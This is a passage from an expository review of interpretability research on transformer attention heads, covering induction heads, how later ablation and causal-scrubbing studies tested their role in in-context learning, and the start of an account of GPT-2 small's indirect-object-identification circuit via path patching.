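They also tested the mechanism in the weights. If the account is right, the matrix in the extra score term should match each token with itself, and the output-value matrix should raise the logit of the attended token, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. In a vocabulary of two tokens, a matrix that adds 2 to each token's own logit has eigenvalues 2 and 2, whereas one that adds 2 to the other token's logit has eigenvalues 2 and −2. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both measures. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads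 by their large K-composition, but they argued that this did not make the test circular, because a large composition term could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. They also warned that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, because a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

Elhage and colleagues' measurements of how strongly two heads compose needed correction. They meant to multiply the heads' matrices and divide the size of the product by the sizes of the two factors, but a bug made the program compute a different quantity, which responded strongly to induction and hid other connections. The original diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token mechanism still holds, but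 the model is less simple than it first appeared. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) proposes an alternative measure, which compares the subspaces that the heads' weight matrices span. It recovers the known links in GPT-2 small's name-picking circuit more clearly than the older score does.

### A definition by test

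Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made a much larger claim: induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They could not multiply out the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must do two things:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
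- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. Scores fall on a continuum, but some heads score far above chance.

Researchers can run this test on any transformer. Tom Lieberum used it to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and published his results in a comment on the paper. The test also does not depend on the mechanism behind the head. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 also forms induction heads in another way, in which an earlier head copies the position of the previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

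A head that passes the test may also do other things. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, commented on a replication in two-layer models. His group replaced the heads' attention with idealised patterns and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained. Attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending only to exact [A][B] … [A] matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. These rules therefore account for most of the induction head's contribution, but leave about a quarter unexplained even in a tiny model.

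Olsson and colleagues also needed a measure of in-context learning. Many researchers use the term for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, the ability that drew attention to GPT-3. Olsson and colleagues used a more general sense, in which a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and their score is

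loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. A drop of 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

This measure does not depend on a choice of tasks, but after the early part of training, the drop is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. Since larger models are also much better at learning tasks from examples, the score must miss much of that ability.

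### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments for their claim, based on 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They began with timing. In models with more than one layer, the drop in loss between the two positions was below 0.15 nats at first, then rose to about 0.4 in a narrow window and stayed there. They put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 3 billion for the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall training loss fell more steeply for a while, leaving a bump in the curve. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

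Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. They compared the model's predictions before and after it on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys" when the name had already appeared in the text. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times until then. Induction would produce both changes.

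Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may have appeared together because they share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the models might be learning at this point to compose heads in general, which would make induction and many other mechanisms possible at once. The shared timing was weaker evidence in the large models (about 15 snapshots each) than in the small ones (200 each). The mechanism may also change after the window even though the score stays constant, because prediction at the 50th token keeps improving and the model may need new methods to maintain the gap.

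Later work shows that the timing depends on how researchers train the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads form after about

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens, where B is the number of texts in each update and C is their length in tokens. Doubling B raises the number of tokens needed by about 55%, but lowers the number of updates by about 23%. The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

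Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. Induction heads formed only when both were high enough, and reliability mattered more. According to the boundary they fitted, if a tenth of all tokens are recurrences, the same token must follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only a hundredth are, the figure rises to about 89%. Models therefore seem to form induction heads when the text repeats itself enough to make them useful.

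Researchers who use training history as evidence about induction heads need model snapshots from the period when those heads form. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only public family of models with early enough snapshots. The first snapshot of OLMo, another open family, comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late.

### Changing the architecture and removing heads

To go beyond coincidence in time, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction would be easy in a single layer. In a "smeared key" model, each head can mix the key at position j with the key before it:

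kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own learned number α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is near 0, the key at "tea" carries information about "green", so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. With this modification, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual.

This result is also evidence against the idea that composition in general is the common cause. A one-layer model has no later heads for earlier ones to compose with, yet its in-context learning improved once the keys were smeared. The experiment does not completely isolate induction, since smearing gives every head access to the preceding token, which heads could also use for other purposes. It also provides little evidence about large models, in which other mechanisms could add to induction or replace it later in training.

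The ablations were the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran a small model once and saved its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head using its saved pattern. Freezing the patterns keeps an ablation from changing where later heads attend, but it also hides the importance of previous-token heads, which contribute to induction through those patterns. From the start of the phase change to the end of training, almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models appeared to come from the induction heads.

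Removing most of the other heads increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explained that a model can often predict a token either from general knowledge of language or from the context. When an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context has more to contribute, and the gap between early and late tokens widens. Using a difference as the measure is a weakness, because an ablation can change it without affecting any mechanism that learns from context.

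The ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head may push an MLP's inputs out of their usual range and cause damage unrelated to the head's role. Backup heads can also hide the importance of the heads they duplicate. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, because the computation needed to test every head grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand times as much computation.

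### From small models to large ones

For examples in larger models, Olsson and colleagues searched a 40-layer model for heads that passed the random-token test and also did something more abstract. One head attended from a word in a translated sentence to the matching place in the original, even when the word order differed. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number depends on the combination. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it had spread its attention evenly over the four combinations.

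In these examples, a head that copies random tokens can also match by meaning. Olsson and colleagues chose a few striking cases, so the examples can't tell us how common this is. The translation head is also a borderline copier, since it scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process its output further.

The known mechanism suggests how one induction head could both repeat text and help translate it. The head compares a query with keys and copies what it finds, whatever the vectors represent. If earlier layers give "temple" in English and in French similar vectors, the same operation could work across the two languages. The rule then becomes [A*][B*] … [A] → [B], where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. For the two-layer model whose weights they had read, Olsson and colleagues could also argue by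 elimination, because the only other candidates were plain copying heads. One-layer models have those too but don't show the same improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues could not trace the mechanism in large models.

Olsson and colleagues' last argument was from continuity. Small and large models go through the same change, with similar amounts of in-context learning before and after it, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same. They also gave the best reason to doubt this. Larger models have more heads and can support kinds of composition that small models cannot. If these form during the same window, together they could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do, and the curves would look the same.

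### Grading the evidence

Olsson and colleagues published a table that grades their evidence for the claims that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. For small attention-only models, they graded the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, they graded it as strong and causal for "some", but medium and causal for "most". For large models, they graded it as medium for both, based on correlations and knowledge of the mechanism for "some" and on correlations alone for "most". They graded each argument in the same way, counting the examples from the 40-layer model only towards plausibility and the continuity argument only as analogy.

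Olsson et al. also listed results that did not fit. In a six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head changed the model's predictions much as undoing the phase change would. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others. They wrote that they expected indirect evidence to become common in interpretability and wanted to establish a norm of reporting it even when inconclusive.

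Papers that cite the work can easily omit the grades. For example, Aoyama and colleagues summarise the paper as claiming that induction heads are "primarily responsible" for in-context learning in language models, although they mention a conflicting result in a footnote. For large models, this claim had the weakest support in the table. Other researchers have since tested it with the ablations that Olsson and colleagues lacked the resources to run.

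## 2022–2026: how much of in-context learning induction heads explain

The case for induction heads combines four claims: that some attention heads match and copy repeated tokens, that they do so through the mechanism Elhage and colleagues read from the weights of a two-layer model, that they form abruptly during training, and that they account for most in-context learning. Later tests have supported some of these claims much better than others.

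Induction heads almost certainly exist. All eight small open models tested in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) had a head that scored at least 0.87 for prefix matching, where a random head would score about 0.01. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that about 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more, and the best scored 0.98.

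### A stricter test of the mechanism

An ordinary ablation shows whether a head matters, but not whether researchers have explained it correctly. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test the explanation itself. A researcher first states which parts of the model compute which quantities. The method then replaces every internal value that, according to this hypothesis, it should be safe to replace:

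- If the hypothesis treats a component as irrelevant, its value comes from a randomly chosen other input.
- If a component matters only because it computes some property, its value comes from another input with the same property.

For example, suppose a model checks whether either of its first two numbers is greater than 3, and the hypothesis is that component A checks the first number. A should give the same result for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, so its value on one input can replace its value on the other. The method makes all such replacements at once. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

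In a companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood researchers applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, using web text that ended in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's normal loss was 0.160. When they gave the two induction heads values from a different text, the loss rose to 0.213, so the heads did contribute. They scored each hypothesis by the share of this 0.053 gap it recovered, from 0% at a loss of 0.213 to 100% at 0.160.

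The simple account consists of three claims about an induction head's inputs. When the researchers tested them separately, the claim that values come only from the attended token recovered 90%. The claim that keys come only from what the previous-token head copied recovered 79%, and the claim that queries come only from the current token recovered 51%. When they tested all three together, the claims recovered 35%.

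The researchers then let the induction heads use more information. They first included the other first-layer heads, but only through their average attention to the current and previous tokens, which raised the score to 62%. Letting queries and keys depend on three consecutive tokens instead of one raised it to 76%. Three first-layer heads mostly attended to copies of the current token anywhere in the text, and treating them as if they attended to the current token brought the score to 86%. The previous-token head behaves differently around quotation marks, full stops and a few short words, and adding a crude rule for these exceptions raised the score to 89%.

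Adam Scherlis's earlier figure of 65% for an induction head was probably higher than 35% because his test covered only where the head attends, not how the head determines where to attend. The simple account identifies a real route, which every refined version kept, but the heads also use a good deal of other information. When the Redwood researchers asked some of the induction-heads paper's authors to guess the score, their guesses were roughly right.

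Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together, and it can overrate a hypothesis that leaves out components working against the behaviour. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that the experiments had shown induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had claimed. Negative results like this led the group to abandon interpretability research a few months later. Other researchers have had more success with the method on very small models, including one trained to do modular arithmetic.

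### How an induction head forms

Induction heads may form abruptly because a previous-token head and an induction head each do little to reduce the loss without the other. Researchers have studied this by clamping, or holding part of the circuit fixed during training, to see how the rest develops.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) uses a model simple enough to prove results about. The input is a list of items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. The model must output that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. Each layer concatenates its output with its input instead of adding the two.

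If items and labels are vectors of D numbers, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the value of D. They assumed that all weights start at zero and that each training step uses the average over all possible data. They also assumed that rotating all the items and labels together leaves the data distribution unchanged, and likewise for the vectors that mark positions. The average gradient G for a block of weights that compares items or labels must then satisfy

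G = F G Fᵀ

for every rotation F. Only multiples of the identity matrix do this, so the whole block reduces to a single number. Blocks that compare positions need at most two numbers, and the remaining blocks stay at zero.

Only three of the 19 numbers grew large in training. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the final item attend to the label that has stored a matching item, and the third makes the model output that label. Together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three numbers change, the head formed in much the same way but slightly sooner. They proved that in this reduced model the three always emerge in the same order, and that the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

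Real language models do not follow this rule. Doubling the length of the training texts lowers the number of updates needed by about 35%, according to the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the artificial task, a longer list adds wrong labels, but the model still learns from only one prediction per list. A longer passage of real text gives the model more predictions to learn from and more repetitions to use. The theory explains how the parts of an induction head develop together, but it can't yet predict when one will form in a language model.

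### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova tested how ablating induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B affects few-shot learning, the ability to do a task from a few examples in the prompt. They ranked the heads by prefix matching and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

In one task, the label was "Foo" if a four-letter sequence alternated two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters were random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B got 91% right. Removing the top 1% of induction heads (about ten) lowered its accuracy to 60%, and removing the top 3% lowered it to 52%, close to guessing. Removing a random 3% of heads lowered it to 80%.

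Another task gave one label to pairs such as a fruit and an animal, and a different label to pairs such as a piece of furniture and a profession. The examples did not repeat words from the question, so the model had to match by category. Removing the top 3% of induction heads lowered accuracy from 99% to 69%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 98%. InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern, mostly with smaller drops.

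Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Blocking the top 3% of heads in this way lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the alternating letters to 59%. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the induction pattern, not some other function of the same heads.

On ordinary classification tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much better the model did with ten examples than with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 64% on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, while removing random heads cut it by 12%. Hate speech detection was an exception, where removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, but acknowledged that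 this kind of ablation cannot show that they are the only one.

### Function-vector heads

A head that scores high for induction may also do something else that helps with few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested one candidate. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers can extract it from certain attention heads and add it to a run without useful examples, and the model will then perform the task. The heads that supply this vector are called function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in three steps:

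1. They ran the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task t and averaged the head's output over those prompts. This average is āₜ.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt p̃, put āₜ in place of the head's output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer y rose.

The score is

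P(y | p̃, head output = āₜ) − P(y | p̃)

averaged over prompts and tasks. If a head raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.25, it scores 0.15.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2. In each model, they compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the scores were related. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked in the same range by function-vector score.

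On 19 tasks that Yin and Steinhardt had not used for scoring, removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads, which hurt more than removing random heads. This agrees with Crosbie and Shutova's result. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test while controlling for overlap between the two kinds of head. When they removed induction heads, they spared any in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still hurt it seriously. This gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

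This comparison is the best evidence against the claim that induction heads account for most few-shot learning, but it slightly favors function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures how much a head helps with few-shot tasks, so heads that score high on some of these tasks will tend to help with others. The induction score instead measures attention on random tokens. The control also leaves intact the heads that perform both functions, so it cannot show how much of their contribution comes from induction.

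Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving long afterwards.

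They considered two explanations. Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn a better one. This fits the one-way change from induction heads to function-vector heads, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so their induction scores fall as the other mechanism develops. If so, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores should hurt in-context learning less, yet it hurt a lot.

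Function-vector heads may also be a mixed group. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them into "writers" and "cancellers", based on two rule-following tasks and three Pythia models.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measure. Olsson and colleagues scored in-context learning by the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and expected this score to correlate with few-shot learning on average. Yin and Steinhardt, who call the score the token-loss difference, found that removing function-vector heads affected few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference, though this gap shrank as models grew.

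*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) suggests why. It compares an ordinary model with one that gains layers during training and one that runs some layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. But when the models predicted ordinary text, the damage from removing induction heads kept growing at later positions, while the damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off.

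If removing function-vector heads added 0.3 to the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, the model would be worse at both positions, but the token-loss difference would stay the same. If removing induction heads added 0.1 at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the difference would shrink by 0.2. The measure therefore gives more weight to mechanisms that become more useful as the text gets longer, such as copying, because a longer text contains more to copy.

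### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Induction heads match one token at a time, so it is hard to see how they could translate a word into one with a different number of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models have separate heads for copying whole words.

To find the concept heads, they used words such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output at the position just before the word's first token, patched it from a prompt in which the word had appeared earlier into one in which it had not, and measured whether this made the second token, "ax", more likely. A head that copies only the next token should have no such effect. For comparison, they also scored heads on copying the next token of a random sequence. The two rankings had little overlap in all four models they tested, each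 with about seven or eight billion parameters. The token heads attended to the next token, while the concept heads attended to the end of the next word, where models tend to store its meaning.

Removing the token heads from Llama-2-7b destroyed its ability to copy nonsense but not to translate. Removing the concept heads impaired its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not to copy verbatim. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since it could use the other route. Without its top 32 token heads, it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

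Feucht and colleagues also distinguished concept heads from function-vector heads. They took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese for "child". Patching function-vector heads between prompts changed the output language but not the word's meaning. In translation, concept heads therefore supply the content and function-vector heads supply the task. The roles overlap, because the strongest concept head in each Llama model was also its strongest function-vector head.

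### Training with copying discouraged

Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that point, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Yin and Steinhardt had suggested suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still appear. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*.

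Researchers trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One model, HAPAX, received no training signal from tokens that an induction head could predict, such as the second "tea" in "green tea and green tea". This excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss. By the end of training, HAPAX was 66% less accurate than the normal model at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads scored above 80% for prefix matching at any point, compared with 12 in the normal model, and its heads developed gradually. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens copied almost as well as the normal one. Whether induction heads form abruptly therefore depends on how much training rewards copying.

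HAPAX still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy from the prompt, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing those of Greece and China. Over 34 such tasks, HAPAX averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right answer can appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time, and HAPAX also developed function-vector heads that mattered for these tasks.

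The token-loss difference, by contrast, rose suddenly in the normal model and got worse in HAPAX. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only at positions where copying could not help, the sudden rise disappeared. The phase change that Olsson and colleagues discovered therefore seems to be mainly the point at which models learn to copy.

Copying was weaker in HAPAX but not absent, so a small amount of induction may still have helped. A stricter version, which also ignored tokens similar to earlier ones, reduced copying by 89%. When the answer could not appear in the examples, this version and the normal model differed significantly on 26 tasks, and the stricter version still did better on 16 of them. The absolute scores are low, and the main results come from one training run per model, though two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

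### The original authors' reply

Most of these findings are compatible with what Olsson and colleagues claimed. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect", and wrote that their case was stronger for the point in training when induction heads form than for the end of training, because a lot could change in between. The later emergence of function-vector heads is one such change.

How much of in-context learning induction heads explain remains an open question for the largest models. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for overlapping heads only in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Crosbie and Shutova studied a 20-billion-parameter model without that control. More recent work has not settled the question even for small models. In the eight models of *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head impaired copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer did at least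 comparable damage. Models with higher induction scores also tended to gain more from context, but with only eight models the relationship was not statistically significant.

A more ambitious reply would count more abstract heads as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis included heads that match and copy approximately, and concept heads fit that description well. Feucht and colleagues cite work that calls function-vector heads "symbolic induction heads" because they perform induction over abstract variables. On this reading, later researchers have found the more abstract kind of induction that Olsson and colleagues expected.

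But Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. In models with more than a billion parameters, most heads that do well on that test seem to contribute little to few-shot learning unless they also have high function-vector scores. Under the broader definition, the claim that induction drives in-context learning may still hold, but researchers would need a new test to identify the heads responsible.

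## 2022: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

Olsson and colleagues started with one type of attention head and asked how much it explains across many models. Wang and colleagues instead took one behaviour of GPT-2 small and tried to find every attention head that contributes to it.

Kevin Wang and colleagues studied a behaviour they called indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object, so the next word should be "Mary". They generated sentences like this from 15 templates, filling them with names from a list of 100 and with everyday places and objects. They varied which of the two names came first, so a model could not succeed by always choosing the first name.

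GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the other name in 99.3% of sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two. But the right name's average probability is only 49%, since the sentence could also continue with a word such as "the". The study explains how the model chooses between the two names, not why it predicts a name at all.

Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it: list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They argued that GPT-2 small does roughly this, with different attention heads performing different steps.

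### A contrast without a repeated name

To find out which heads matter, the researchers needed similar sentences without the information the task requires. They kept the templates but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so neither Alice nor Bob is the obvious answer.

The researchers also used these sentences to compute the averages for mean ablation. In an early version of the work, they had mistakenly averaged each head's output over the original task sentences. Those averages no longer indicated which name was repeated, but they still indicated that some name was, so removing the heads that detect the repetition seemed to have little effect. The researchers also calculated a separate average for each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

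Different contrasts reveal different parts of the computation, and Heimersheim and Nanda compare several for this task. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" lets patching find components that track who the indirect object is, but it misses components that detect only that a name is repeated, because both sentences repeat one. Changing all three names, as Wang and colleagues did, is the broadest of these options and suits a search for every relevant component.

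### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output and lets the change spread through all later layers. This can show that the head matters, but not whether it affects the model's output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. It measures the effect of a sender head on a chosen receiver, which can be the final logits or another head's queries, keys or values.

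1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the contrast sentence, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its output from the contrast sentence and hold all other heads at their original outputs.
3. During this run, record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original sentence once more, put the recorded value into the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.
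5. Compare the logit difference with the original one, and average the change over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Suppose head A affects the answer only by changing where head B attends, and ordinary patching of A lowers the logit difference by 2. Path patching from A to the logits will then show no change, because B is held fixed, while path patching from A to B's queries will show the full drop of 2. A "direct" path can still run through MLPs, since the method freezes only the other attention heads.

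Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its output can be written with a separate copy of the input x for each path:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Normally all four copies are the same. To test the claim that the second layer does not use the first layer's output, a researcher replaces only x₃ with a contrast input. If the claim is true, y should not change.

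### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues first used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and worked back towards the input in the same way. They found 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it contributes |
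|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals where the name occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | signals the same by another route |
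| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | names | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | names, in varying ways | take over when the name movers are missing |

Patching the three name movers' direct paths to the logits lowered the logit difference most. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

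This pattern suggests that name movers copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's output-value matrix, which simulates the head attending only to that name. They converted the result to logits and counted how often the name was among the top five. This share, called the copy score, was above 95% for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test is good evidence for the label because it measures what the head's weights do to names in general, regardless of where the head attends in these sentences.

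If name movers copy any name, something must direct them to "Mary". A head's behaviour can change through its values, keys or queries. The values seemed only to carry the name, and the keys at "Mary" are unlikely to help much because the model computes them before it reaches the second "John". The researchers therefore patched paths into the name movers' queries at the final word, and found four heads with a large effect. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

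### A name and a place

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John". Their output could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where "John" first appeared. Both signals lead to the same answer in ordinary task sentences, so Wang and colleagues constructed sentences in which they conflict.

For example, the researchers swapped the first two names to give "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which keeps the repeated name but changes the position where it first occurs. They also used sentences with new names in the same arrangement, which changes the repeated name but keeps its position. They then patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each kind of sentence into the original run and measured the logit difference.

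| Name in the patched signal | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The indirect object | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the six results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one. T is 1 when the signal contains the subject's name, 0 for an unrelated name, and −1 for the indirect object's name. The formula's average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals reversed, for instance, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value is −3.16, so "John" now has a higher logit than "Mary", by about the same margin that "Mary" had originally.

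Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. When only the position is reversed, the model usually prefers "John", even though the S-inhibition heads still mark "John" as the name to avoid. Wang and colleagues described the heads as communicating by pointers, because they pass on where something is instead of the thing itself.

The content of the position signal was less clear. Adding words at the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57, so the signal does not depend on a word's absolute position. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". But the longer sentences also kept the names in the same order, so the test could not distinguish distance from order. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues later used sparse autoencoders on this circuit and concluded, in *Interpreting Attention Layer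 Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), that the signal depends on whether the repeated name first came before or after "and".

### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" without attending to it, so earlier heads must have stored that information at the second "John". Wang and colleagues patched paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four heads with significant effects. Two attend from the second "John" to the first, and the other two attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John".

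The first pair are duplicate token heads. On sequences of random tokens that occurred twice, both were among the three heads in the model that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence. The second pair behave like induction heads. To confirm this, the researchers looked for heads that affect the second pair's keys at "went". They found two that attend mainly to the previous token, as the induction mechanism requires. On repeated random tokens, both heads in the second pair were among the five with the highest prefix-matching scores and the twenty that contributed most to predicting the next token.

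In other text, an induction head at this position would help predict "went", the word that followed the first "John". Here, later heads use its output to locate the first "John". The researchers patched in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences that arranged the names differently. This reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the name but kept its position, the reduction was less than 8% as large. These early heads therefore supply the position signal and very little of the name signal.

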